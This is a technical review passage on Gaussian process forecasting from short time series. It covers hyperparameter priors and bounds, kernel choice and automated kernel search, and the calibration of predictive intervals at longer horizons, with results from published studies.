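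With five points, bounding only the length-scale gave the best result less often than using no bounds. If the bound rules out short length-scales, the fit can attribute the variation to noise, and Topa and Honkela show this happening in a 7-point data set. In that data set, bounding only the noise left the length-scale too short, but with both bounds the fit followed the true function reasonably well.

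Once there were 15 data points, each set-up had close to 25% of the wins on squared error, as expected if the bounds made no difference. The noise bounds still mattered for the log score, where the two set-ups that used them had 75% of the wins. These percentages don't show how large the wins were. The noise range also contained the true value of 0.09, so the experiment measures the benefit of *correct* outside knowledge.

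The experiment also mostly tests gap-filling. The readings run from −5 to 6 and the test points from −6 to 5, so nine of the ten test points lie inside the window and the tenth lies just before it. A length-scale that is too short harms a forecast differently. In the 7-point example, the correlation between the last reading and the signal one spacing later is 0.13 under the fitted kernel, so the forecast is close to the mean and its variance is 98% of σ_f². This forecast is useless but not overconfident. Overconfident forecasts come from a length-scale that is too long combined with too little noise, which a lower bound does not prevent. Topa and Honkela suggest a uniform prior from the lower bound up to the span of the window, which restricts the length-scale at both ends.

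### The same problem in real data

Topa and Honkela next fitted 6,795 fruit-fly genes with models in which a differential equation links each gene to its regulator. For three of the four regulators, no unrestricted fit had a length-scale below the bound, but 13.9% did for the fourth, whose signal was weak and sharply peaked. When they fixed the noise variance at values from an earlier processing step, the shares became 1.8%, 1.9%, 5.3% and 7.1%. Correct noise values thus made short length-scales less common for the worst regulator but introduced them for the other three, so here too restricting one hyperparameter could shift the error to another.

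Topa and Honkela's 2015 follow-up of the same title ranked about 1.26 million genetic variants in evolving fruit-fly populations by how strongly their frequencies changed over time. Each variant had ten readings at five time points, and the ranking compared the marginal likelihood of a changing signal with that of a constant one. About 10% of the highly ranked variants ranked highly because their fits had very small length-scales. After inspecting the fits, Topa and Honkela recommended a lower bound of about Δt on the length-scale.

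Replicates, several readings taken at the same time point, are the most direct way to separate signal from noise. They share one signal value whatever the length-scale, so they can differ only because of noise. Topa and Honkela describe an earlier method that uses the variance among replicates as an approximate lower limit for the noise and the total variance of the data as an upper limit.

### Sums and products of kernels

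A single squared exponential or Matérn kernel cannot continue a trend or repeat a season beyond the observed data. Adding kernel components solves this, but each one brings two or three more hyperparameters. Kitagawa's fits to the yearly sunspot record, which used 70 readings spread over the record and held out the rest, show the drawback of these extra hyperparameters.

| Kernel | Log marginal likelihood of the fitted readings | Log score on the held-out readings |
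|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −97.9 | −86.1 |
| Squared exponential + periodic | −88.6 | −112.0 |
| Squared exponential × cosine | −92.0 | −165.3 |
| Squared exponential × periodic | −85.0 | −114.3 |

All three composite kernels fitted the 70 readings better than the plain kernel but predicted the held-out ones worse, although they agreed on a period of about 11.2 years. The held-out years lie between fitted ones, where a flexible smooth curve does well. The plain kernel's length-scale was only two years, so its forecasts would return to the mean within half a cycle. This test therefore cannot show which kernel would forecast best.

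On a seasonal series of wholesale hardware sales, the sum of a linear, a squared exponential and a periodic kernel was best on both the 70 fitted readings and the held-out ones. Removing the periodic part gave nearly the same marginal likelihood as removing the squared exponential part (13.9 against 14.4), but a much worse log score on the held-out readings (−24.9 against 20.0). It was hard to tell from the fitted readings how much the season mattered, but anyone who knows the business would have included it. A periodic kernel alone could not follow the trend, so the fit reduced the signal variance to almost zero and treated everything as noise.

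Two experiments suggest that an unnecessary component does little harm if its hyperparameters have priors. *Warped Input Gaussian Processes for Time Series Forecasting* (Tolpin, 2019) used vague log-normal priors and added a periodic component to a model for simulated series. On series without a season, the average minus log score was 0.2387 with the component and 0.2384 without it. On seasonal series, the component improved the score from −0.328 to −0.368. The forecasting method of Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon, described below, is based on this idea.

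### The spectral mixture kernel

Instead of choosing components by hand, Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, estimate the spectral density itself. They model it as a mixture of Q bell curves. For a gap r between two times, the resulting spectral mixture kernel is

> k(r) = Σ w_q exp(−2π² r² v_q) cos(2π r μ_q)

where q runs from 1 to Q. Each component is a wave with period 1/μ_q and variance w_q. Its regularity depends on v_q: a narrow bell curve describes a cycle that persists for a long time, and a wide one describes a cycle that soon loses its rhythm. With enough components, the formula can approximate any stationary kernel.

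Wilson and Adams fitted a spectral mixture kernel with Q = 10 components to 200 monthly carbon dioxide levels and forecast the next 301. Its mean squared error was 9.5, against 980 to 1,200 for four standard kernels. On airline passenger numbers, with 96 months to fit and 48 to forecast, its mean squared error was 460, against 4,200 to 46,000. Both series combine a strong trend with a yearly cycle, which none of the four standard kernels can represent alone, so these results are weak evidence of how the mixture would compare with a sensible sum of kernels.

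Another of their tests shows the danger of overfitting a short series. They drew 100 points from a process with a Matérn 3/2 kernel and fitted the mixture, which kept four of its ten components. The mixture's log marginal likelihood was −133, compared with −138 for the kernel that generated the data, and a better fit than the true model's is a sign of overfitting. In large samples, each unnecessary parameter raises the maximised log-likelihood by about half a unit on average. Four components have twelve hyperparameters, so a gain of 5 is about what chance would produce.

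If every v_q is near zero, the modelled signal is a sum of pure waves, each with an unknown amplitude and phase. Five waves have ten unknowns, so they can pass exactly through almost any ten readings. If the fit also sets the noise to zero, the forecasts have almost no uncertainty at any horizon, even though the waves may be unrelated to the real signal.

### Automatic search over kernels

Duvenaud and colleagues introduced the standard automatic search in 2013. It starts with a few base kernels, tries adding or multiplying in another or replacing one, keeps the best result and repeats. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where lower is better:

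> BIC = −2 log p(y | best hyperparameters) + (number of hyperparameters) × log n

Islam, Padhy and colleagues (2026) note in *The Kernel Manifold* that three base kernels and two operations produce dozens to hundreds of combinations. Their method places kernels with similar behaviour close together and searches that space with fewer evaluations. But its objective is still the marginal likelihood, so a more efficient search could find an overfitted kernel sooner.

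The BIC penalty is weak when n is small. A new component with three hyperparameters has to raise the log-likelihood by 3.5 at n = 10 and by 6.9 at n = 100. By the usual large-sample approximation, a useless component passes this test by chance about 7% of the time at n = 10 and 0.3% of the time at n = 100. If a search tried 20 useless components with independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be 79% at n = 10 and 6% at n = 100. The approximation is poor for such small samples, but useless components are clearly more likely to pass when n is small.

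Even on longer records, a better fit does not guarantee a better forecast. Lee, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline*, compared several methods on seven well-known series. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, averaged over the series.

| Method | Error on fitted data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential kernel | 0.042 | 0.312 |
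| ARIMA | 0.275 | 0.283 |
| Automatic Statistician (search scored by BIC) | 0.023 | 0.302 |
| BoxLM (a language model proposes kernels) | 0.015 | 0.347 |
| Lee and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini | 0.013 | 0.107 |

The Automatic Statistician, a system that grew out of the 2013 method, nearly halved the plain kernel's error on the fitted data but barely changed the test error. ARIMA, a standard family of autoregressive models, fitted the data far less closely but forecast slightly better than either.

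### Search with language models

Language models may help with short series because they add knowledge that isn't in the data. Lee and colleagues have a vision-language model examine plots of the data and propose kernels. A second model then scores each fitted curve on how well it matches the data and whether its pattern continues sensibly beyond them. The method adds this score to the BIC. With the BIC alone, the test error could rise over successive rounds while the training error fell.

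The large gain in the table should be treated with some caution. The airline and carbon dioxide series are textbook examples that were probably in the language models' training data. Adding the visual score clearly reduced the error on one of four series, made almost no difference on two and increased it on the fourth. The scoring instructions also penalise wide uncertainty bands, including bands that widen suddenly outside the data. Bands forecast from a short window should often widen quickly, so this rule could favour overconfident kernels, and root-mean-square error would not detect the problem.

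*Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (Suwandi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes CAKE, a method designed for few observations. CAKE gives a language model the data and a set of kernels with their BIC scores, and asks it to combine two of the kernels or replace a part of one. It keeps the ten best kernels and repeats the process as new data arrive. CAKE is meant to choose the next experiment in an optimisation problem, so good results there are only indirect evidence about forecasting.

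Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, let coding agents write new kernels as short programs. An arbitrary formula may not be a valid kernel, and an invalid kernel can produce negative variances. In their stress tests, 22% to 58% of the unrestricted programs that passed a first numerical check failed at other input scales or dimensions. Their system, Kernaut, avoids this problem by letting the agents write only components, which fixed rules assemble into a valid kernel.

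Kernaut selects a kernel on some series, freezes it, and fits only the overall variance and the noise to a new series. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy searched for a kernel on monthly records of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, then forecast 48 months of three other gases. The average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) over those three records was 0.091 for the kernel chosen by validation, 0.145 for CAKE and 0.205 for a squared exponential kernel. AutoGP, which infers a new kernel structure for every window and averages several forecasts, scored 0.120.

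Most of that advantage came from windows in which time was reversed. On ordinary forward forecasts, the selected kernel scored 0.034, worse than CAKE at 0.022 and AutoGP at 0.028. Another discovered kernel had the best CRPS of the discovered kernels on the first test gas, 0.019, but did worse than the selected kernel in all 60 windows of the other two gases. Choosing a kernel because it does well on a single record can therefore overfit that record, even when no hyperparameter changes.

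These training windows had at least 216 months, so they were not short. A test on simulated diabetes patients is closer to the short-series case. It used virtual children for the kernel search, adolescents for selection and adults for testing. With two past episodes per adult patient, the discovered kernels reduced the normalised squared error of glucose forecasts by 38% to 67% compared with a tuned Matérn kernel. With six episodes, the structure learned from other patients helped less, and the reduction was 0% to 23%.

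### Priors learned from other series

Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, avoid the search altogether. They use the same sum of kernels for every series:

> periodic + linear + squared exponential + two spectral mixture components

With the period fixed at one year and a noise term added, twelve hyperparameters remain, far too many to estimate freely from 40 quarterly readings. But fitting the variances can in effect remove unneeded components, because a component with a very small variance contributes almost nothing.

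To find plausible hyperparameter values, Corani and colleagues took 350 monthly series from M3, a large forecasting competition, and scaled each to mean 0 and variance 1. They then fitted a hierarchical model to all the series together. The model assumes that each series has its own hyperparameters, drawn from shared log-normal distributions. They used the estimated distributions as priors for new series, with time measured in years.

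| Hyperparameter | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Every variance, including the noise | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Length-scale of the periodic kernel | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Length-scale of the squared exponential kernel | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| First mixture component, length-scale | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First mixture component, cosine scale | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Second mixture component, length-scale | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Second mixture component, cosine scale | 5.0 | 25.8 |

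These priors are loose. Because they are log-normal, with a 95th percentile about five times the median, their 5th percentile is about a fifth of the median, and the central 90% covers a factor of more than 25. They mainly guide the fit to the right order of magnitude. For a new series, Corani and colleagues maximise the prior times the marginal likelihood. The optimisation starts from a single point and usually takes less than a second.

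### Results on the M1 and M3 competitions

The test covered 2,654 series from M3 and an earlier competition, M1, excluding the 350 used for the priors. The median training length was 40 readings for the 203 quarterly M1 series, 44 for the 756 quarterly M3 series, 66 for the 617 monthly M1 series and 115 for the 1,078 monthly M3 series. The forecasts covered the next 8 quarters or 18 months. The methods used for comparison were exponential smoothing, which gives recent readings more weight, an automatic ARIMA procedure, and the same sum of kernels without priors. The table gives the median scores. MAE is the mean absolute error, in units of the training data's standard deviation.

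| Data | Score | With priors | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Without priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 quarterly | MAE | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | CRPS | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| | Log score | −1.07 | −1.41 | −1.44 | −2.66 |
| M3 quarterly | MAE | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | CRPS | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| | Log score | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.94 | −1.61 |
| M1 monthly | MAE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
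| | CRPS | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Log score | −1.13 | −1.27 | −1.28 | −1.67 |
| M3 monthly | MAE | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| | CRPS | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| | Log score | −1.01 | −1.05 | −1.06 | −1.23 |

The model with priors had the best median in every row except the MAE on quarterly M3 data, where it scored 0.42 and exponential smoothing and ARIMA both scored 0.41, a difference that was not statistically significant. It improved significantly on these two methods in 19 of 24 comparisons, using a test that treats differences below 0.01 as ties.

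Without priors, the same kernel was worse than both standard methods on every score. The loss in log score was largest for the shortest series: 1.59 on quarterly M1 data, 0.76 on quarterly M3, 0.54 on monthly M1 and 0.22 on monthly M3. The MAE rose more evenly, by 23% to 32%, so the lack of priors seems to have harmed the forecast variances most for the shortest series. The version without priors also started from a single point, so part of the loss may have come from stopping at a poor local maximum of the likelihood. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the priors helped by making the optimisation easier.

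The priors were based on monthly M3 series but also worked well on other data, with the largest gains on quarterly M1 series. Corani and colleagues kept them unchanged for 370 electricity-demand series with 1,000 training readings each, adding a second periodic kernel to cover both daily and weekly cycles. The GP's median MAE was 0.26, against 0.30 for TBATS and 0.29 for Prophet, two forecasting methods for series with several seasonal cycles. Its CRPS was 0.19, against 0.23 and 0.21, and its log score was −0.37, against −0.60 and −0.49.

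Earlier realisations of the same process, such as many past learning curves, can supply more than ranges for the hyperparameters. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the covariance directly from them, so the forecast can follow patterns that no standard kernel describes. This requires a collection of comparable series. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) needs only one series because it puts a prior on the kernel's structure as well as its hyperparameters, and it can weigh several structures instead of selecting only the best one.

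### A procedure for a new short series

1. Fix whatever is known from outside the data. The calendar or the physics of the process often gives the period, and an instrument's specification or replicate readings give the noise variance. Choose the smoothness from knowledge of the process too, since a few noisy readings cannot determine ν. Include a trend or a seasonal component if there is a reason to expect one, even if the window is too short to show it.

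2. Borrow from related series if there are any. Scale them in the same way as the new series, fit the same kernel to each and use the spread of the estimates as log-normal priors. The priors from M3 are a reasonable start for monthly or quarterly business data scaled to variance 1, but there is no evidence that they suit laboratory or medical measurements.

3. Bound the hyperparameters that remain unknown. For a squared exponential kernel, keep the length-scale between about Δt and the span of the window, and for Matérn 3/2 start at about 2Δt. Unless the noise variance is known, give it a lower limit as well as an upper one. Relax the upper limit on the length-scale only if there is good reason to think the signal varies more slowly than the window can show, because longer length-scales usually make the forecast more confident.

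4. Estimate what is left, which should ideally be only the length-scale and the signal variance. Maximise the prior times the marginal likelihood from several starting points. An estimate that lands on one of its bounds usually means that the data did not determine it.

5. Repeat the forecast with the length-scale halved and doubled. In the earlier example with two readings, length-scales that fitted almost equally well gave very different forecast variances. If the likelihoods are similar and the forecasts are not, report the wider interval or average over the hyperparameters.

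6. Test the model by forecasting the last few readings from the earlier ones. With 20 readings, forecasts from the first 14, 15 and so on up to 19 give six one-step errors to compare with those of exponential smoothing. Readings removed from the middle of the window test only how well the model fills gaps.

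## Is the predictive variance calibrated at longer horizons?

If the kernel, mean function and hyperparameters are all correct, the forecast distribution is exact and its intervals have the right coverage at every horizon. Miscalibration therefore comes from errors in the model, and which errors matter depends on the horizon. Close to the last reading, the predictive variance depends mostly on the noise and on how fast the signal moves, both of which can be estimated fairly well from a short window. At long horizons, the forecast under a stationary kernel approaches the prior mean with variance σ_f² + σ_n², and a window of a few length-scales contains little information about σ_f² or the mean. Intervals from short windows therefore tend to be too narrow, especially at long horizons, although some errors make them too wide.

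### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Forecasts at horizon h are calibrated if, for every probability q, a fraction q of outcomes across many forecasts at that horizon falls below the forecast's q-quantile. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, set a similar requirement for interpolation, where the fraction of locations at which the interval contains the true value should match the stated probability.

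A calibrated forecast need not be accurate (have a mean close to the outcome) or sharp (have narrow intervals), and among calibrated forecasts the sharpest is the most useful. For a zero-mean signal with an exponential kernel and unit variance, a forecast that ignores the data and always gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is calibrated, with a 95% interval of ±1.96. A Gaussian process with the right kernel and noise-free readings is also calibrated, but at a horizon h of 0.1 times the length scale ℓ, its 95% interval is only ±0.83 around a much better mean.

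### Measures of calibration

Most checks start from the standardised error z = (y − m)/s, where y is the outcome, m the forecast mean and s the predicted standard deviation of a new reading, including noise. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) computes coverage as the share of errors with |z| below the normal cut-off, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It also reports the average of z², which is 1 for a calibrated forecast, above 1 if the forecast is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. The paper also gives 1 as the calibrated value for the median of z², but for a calibrated normal forecast the median is about 0.45.

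The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration at all probability levels, while coverage checks one level at a time. The PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to values below the outcome. For a normal forecast it is Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the outcome minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast standard deviation. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 and 1 if the forecasts are overconfident, near 0.5 if they are underconfident, and toward one end if the mean is biased.

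The CRPS and the log score combine calibration with sharpness and accuracy. For a normal forecast,

> CRPS = s [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]
>
> log score = −½ z² − log s − ½ log 2π

where φ is the standard normal density. The table shows how the measures respond when the mean is right but the stated standard deviation is wrong. The CRPS is in units of the true standard deviation.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of a 90% interval | Average CRPS | Loss in average log score |
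|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the true value | 26% | 0.70 | 10.4 |
| Half | 59% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Correct | 90% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Double | 99.9% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Halving the standard deviation worsens the CRPS by only 8%, and doubling it by 16%. The log score penalizes halving more than doubling, and it penalizes extreme overconfidence very heavily. An analyst who reports only the CRPS can therefore overlook intervals that miss four times as often as they should. The fits without priors on the M1 and M3 series lost most in log score on the shortest series, which points to overconfidence.

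All four measures need a separate value for each horizon. If 90% intervals have 96% coverage over the first nine months and 84% over the next nine, their average coverage is exactly 90%. Errors are larger at long horizons, so those horizons dominate a pooled CRPS. Pooling different kinds of series can also hide failures. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), one forecaster's 80% intervals had an average coverage between 80% and 83% at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

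### What one short series can show

Over 18 held-out months, a calibrated 90% interval contains 16.2 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. It contains all 18 outcomes 15% of the time and 14 or fewer 10% of the time. An interval whose true coverage is only 75% still contains 15 or more outcomes 31% of the time. The average squared standardized error, z², uses more of the information, but over 18 independent errors it has a standard deviation of 0.33 around its ideal value of 1.

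These figures assume independent errors, but errors along a single forecast path are correlated because a shock in the third month still affects the signal in the fourth. If the correlation between standardised errors is 0.8 for neighbouring months and decays geometrically with distance, the standard deviation of the count rises from 1.3 to about 2.2. The 18 months then provide about as much information as six independent months.

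Starting forecasts from several points in the series helps mainly at short horizons. With 30 readings, of which the first fit needs 12, the analyst gets 18 one-step forecasts but only 7 forecasts twelve steps ahead, which overlap heavily. Measuring 90% coverage at one horizon with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points takes about 400 independent forecasts, which only a large collection of series can supply. The 1,078 monthly M3 series used by Corani and colleagues would give a standard error of about 0.9 points at each horizon if the series were independent.

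### Hyperparameters treated as known

The forecast formulas ignore uncertainty in the fitted hyperparameters, so their intervals are usually too narrow. Even for independent readings, a normal 95% interval built from the maximum-likelihood mean and variance of ten readings contains only about 89% of new ones.

Correlated readings make the problem worse because a short window shows only part of the signal's range. Suppose the signal has an exponential kernel, and the analyst subtracts the window's average and uses the remaining variance as σ_f². The predictive variance far ahead is then too small, and the window's average is also a poor estimate of the long-run mean. The table assumes a continuous, noise-free window.

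| Length of window | Stated variance, share of σ_f² | Actual error variance, share of σ_f² | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 0.26 | 1.74 | 56% |
| 2ℓ | 0.43 | 1.57 | 70% |
| 5ℓ | 0.68 | 1.32 | 84% |
| 20ℓ | 0.91 | 1.10 | 93% |

The remaining variance also differs between windows, which lowers these coverages further. Coverage falls less at short horizons because the forecast variance there depends mainly on the ratio σ_f²/ℓ, which can be estimated fairly well even from a short window.

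The simulations in *Foundation or Formula?* fit this pattern, though they test classical methods, not Gaussian processes. With 24 readings, the classical intervals contained too few outcomes, but from 96 readings onwards their coverage reached or exceeded the stated probability. A misfit can also make the intervals just after the last reading too wide, because a length-scale that is too short brings the forecast back to the mean too soon, with a variance near its upper limit.

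### A kernel with the wrong smoothness

Assuming the wrong smoothness has the largest effect at short horizons. The next table uses the earlier example of a noise-free Matérn 3/2 signal modelled with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale ℓ/√3, but gives the model's actual error variance instead of a lower limit. It also includes a model that is too rough, an exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ that forecasts from the last value. Both models use the true σ_f².

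| Horizon | Too smooth: stated variance | Too smooth: actual | Coverage of 95% interval | Too rough: stated variance | Too rough: actual | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1ℓ | 0.0004 | 0.0060 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.03 | >99.9% |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.17 | 0.31 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 98% |
| ℓ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 96% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 96% |
| 2ℓ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 95% |

At short horizons, the kernel that is too smooth gives intervals that are far too narrow, and the one that is too rough gives intervals that are far too wide. By a horizon of two length-scales, both are calibrated because both forecasts have returned to the same mean and variance. A calibration test at long horizons therefore cannot confirm that the kernel's smoothness is right.

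### Changing volatility

With fixed hyperparameters, a calm window and a turbulent one produce equally wide intervals. Suppose the error variance is half its average in calm periods and 1.5 times the average in turbulent ones, and each occurs half the time. A 90% interval based on the average variance contains 98% of outcomes in calm periods and 82% in turbulent ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, so the usual check of overall coverage does not reveal the miscalibration.

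*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) measures calibration at a fixed horizon by computing coverage over rolling stretches of 100 outcomes and averaging the squared deviations from the target. A short series has too few outcomes for this check. The model's intervals are least reliable at horizons shorter than the time volatility takes to change, because the model ignores the current level of volatility, which is still informative at those horizons. At longer horizons, calm and turbulent outcomes mix, so the average variance is appropriate, but extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution. In the example, 1.8% of outcomes fall outside a 99% interval.

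### Shifts, trends and non-normal errors

A change in level or trend after the window ends adds a bias to the forecast. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines persistent bias separately for each horizon, as an average of recent signed errors that is nonzero and changes slowly. A sudden shift in level adds the same bias at all later horizons, but it reduces coverage most where the stated intervals are narrow.

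An unmodelled trend makes calibration worse at longer horizons, because the bias grows in proportion to h while the stated variance of a stationary kernel levels off. If the trend moves the series by one stated standard deviation every ten steps, a 95% interval contains 83% of outcomes ten steps ahead, 48% at twenty and 15% at thirty. A stationary kernel also understates the variance of a signal that drifts at random. In the earlier comparison of Brownian motion with the exponential kernel, the true variance five length-scales ahead was ten times the stated one, so a 95% interval would contain at most 46% of outcomes. Using a drifting kernel for a signal that returns to its mean makes the intervals increasingly too wide.

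Non-normal errors distort some intervals more than others, even when the stated variance is exactly right. One example is errors that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

| Stated probability | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 96% |
| 99% | 98% |

The 95% interval looks almost perfectly calibrated, but the 50% interval is much too wide, and outcomes fall outside the 99% interval twice as often as they should. If only the shocks at each step are heavy-tailed, this distortion fades at longer horizons, because the forecast error is then a sum of many independent shocks, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. It does not fade if the quantity itself is skewed, as many positive quantities are, but modelling the logarithm often removes most of that skew.

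### What fitting the scale of the kernel can repair

The simplest way to correct a wrong variance is to multiply the whole kernel by a scale parameter σ². For n noise-free readings y with kernel matrix K, maximum likelihood gives σ² = yᵀK⁻¹y/n. This scaling leaves the forecast mean unchanged and multiplies every variance by σ². Theorists have asked whether σ² can compensate for a kernel of the wrong smoothness as noise-free readings become denser in a fixed interval.

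Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, prove that fitting the kernel's scale by maximum likelihood can partly correct the predictive variance for Matérn and similar kernels. If the true function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the fitted scale grows with the number of observations, n, and widens the intervals. If it is smoother, the scale shrinks, but the model becomes underconfident when the function is much smoother. At worst, the predicted standard deviation falls faster than the actual error by a factor of √n, which the paper calls "slowly" overconfident. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence can be much worse. The proofs do not cover fitting a length-scale at the same time.

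Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the scale σ² by predicting each reading from all the others and averaging the squared standardised errors. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, compare it with maximum likelihood for a Brownian motion kernel, which has smoothness 1/2. The intervals shrink at the same rate as the errors up to a true smoothness of about 1 with maximum likelihood and about 3/2 with cross-validation. For smoother functions, they are too wide. In an example with smoothness 3/2, maximum likelihood gave σ² = 0.067 and cross-validation 0.019, so the maximum likelihood intervals were nearly twice as wide.

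For very smooth functions, errors at the ends of the interval dominate the cross-validation estimate, because a reading at the end has neighbours on only one side. Naslidnyk and colleagues leave the end points out of the estimate and get well-matched intervals for a still wider range of functions. This is the wrong change for forecasting, because it removes the term that most resembles a forecast, the prediction of the last reading from the earlier ones.

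A forecast also has to be calibrated at several horizons, and one factor cannot fix them all. Suppose the signal is a fractional Brownian motion, whose change over a gap r has variance r^(2H). At H = 1/2 this is ordinary Brownian motion. With a larger H the signal is smoother and its movements tend to continue, and with a smaller H they tend to reverse. Under a Brownian motion kernel, the maximum-likelihood scale is the average squared change between neighbouring readings divided by Δt, which is Δt^(2H − 1) on average. The forecast is the last value, with a stated variance of Δt^(2H − 1) h and an actual error variance of h^(2H), so

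> actual variance / stated variance = (h/Δt)^(2H − 1)

| Steps ahead | H = 0.2: actual / stated variance | H = 0.8: actual / stated variance | H = 0.8: coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 57% |

For both signals, the theory predicts well-matched intervals inside the window, and the one-step forecasts are calibrated. At longer horizons, the intervals become increasingly too wide for the rough signal and too narrow for the smooth one. The fitted scale sets the width of the first interval, and the kernel alone determines how the width grows after that.

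### Atmospheric seeing, two hours ahead

In astronomy, seeing is the width, in arcseconds, to which atmospheric turbulence blurs the image of a star. Medlej, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) forecast seeing at the summit of Maunakea in Hawaii in *Short-Term Turbulence Prediction for Seeing Using Machine Learning*. They put measurements made every 90 seconds from 2009 to 2024 on a ten-minute grid, and used two hours of data (12 values) to forecast the next two hours.

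Their Gaussian process has time as its input and an exponential kernel. They subtracted each window's mean and fixed the length-scale, signal variance and noise variance at the average of their estimates from 500 randomly chosen windows. They compared it with a recurrent neural network (RNN), a longer-memory version (LSTM) and FLOTS, a network that turns a normal distribution into one of almost any shape. Only FLOTS and the Gaussian process produce uncertainty estimates.

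| Model | Root-mean-square error two hours ahead |
|---|---|
| LSTM | about 0.20″ |
| FLOTS | about 0.20″ |
| Gaussian process | about 0.22″ |
| RNN | about 0.22″ |

Longer windows, up to six hours, made almost no difference to the Gaussian process and slightly worsened the networks. The LSTM and Gaussian process forecasts correlated most strongly with observations over most of the two hours. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Short-Term Atmospheric Seeing Forecasting*, a companion paper by Medlej, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), reports that the Gaussian process did well at short lead times but performed worse relative to the other models as the horizon grew.

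The data split may make the networks look better than they are. Successive windows start ten minutes apart, so two neighbouring examples of 24 values share 23 of them. Medlej and colleagues randomly shuffled all 71,906 examples and put 81.5% into training, 8.5% into validation and 10% into the test set. So about 97% of the test examples away from the edges of a record have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A large network can partly memorise these neighbours, but a Gaussian process with three fixed hyperparameters cannot. A gap of 0.02″ could shrink or vanish if the test and training examples came from different nights.

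Medlej and colleagues found that the Gaussian process was overconfident in its joint forecast of all 12 values. They counted how often the whole observed path fell inside the region of highest stated probability, which is a stricter test than coverage at a single horizon. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the stated one in every direction, a 90% interval for one value still contains 83% of outcomes, but a 90% region for 12 values contains only 62%. The published curves do not separate the horizons, so they do not show how much of the overconfidence arises at ten minutes and how much at two hours.

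They then corrected the stated distribution by raising its density to a power that depends on the probability level. In a case study from August 2010, the correction widened the intervals most at long lead times. This does not prove that the intervals were worst there, because for a normal forecast a constant power multiplies every variance by the same factor, which adds the most width where the intervals are already widest. Coverage was still clearly off target after the correction. A more flexible version improved it only modestly, leaving errors at both low and high probabilities.

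Medlej and colleagues blame the normal distribution, the single time-scale of the kernel, and a turbulence whose variance changes with the weather. They present the model as a simple baseline and not as the best a Gaussian process could do. Two details of the set-up may also have contributed:

- The published formula for the forecast variance leaves out σ_n². If the computation did too, the intervals are too narrow for noisy readings, mainly at short lead times.
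- Subtracting the average of a two-hour window removes slow variation from the data, which lowers the fitted signal variance and narrows the intervals at long lead times. Medlej and colleagues also tried averaging over an unknown constant mean and found nearly the same uncertainty, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

### Power demand, a year ahead

Prediction intervals can still be good at a horizon of a year. Baviera and Messuti (2020), in *Daily Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Power Consumption in North-East England*, fitted a model to two years of daily household demand and forecast the third. They modelled the logarithm of demand as a trend, a yearly and weekly pattern and 0.819 times the previous day's value, plus a Gaussian process that depends on the weather and the time of year. The variance of each forecast includes the variance carried over from the day before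 and the covariances between the Gaussian process values. They compared this model with the same linear model without weather and with a version that has linear weather effects.

| | Linear model | With linear weather effects | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% interval | 76.4% | 78.1% | 85.5% |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 86.0% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
| Coverage of 99% interval | 94.8% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
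| Mean absolute percentage error | 9.94% | 5.90% | 4.59% |

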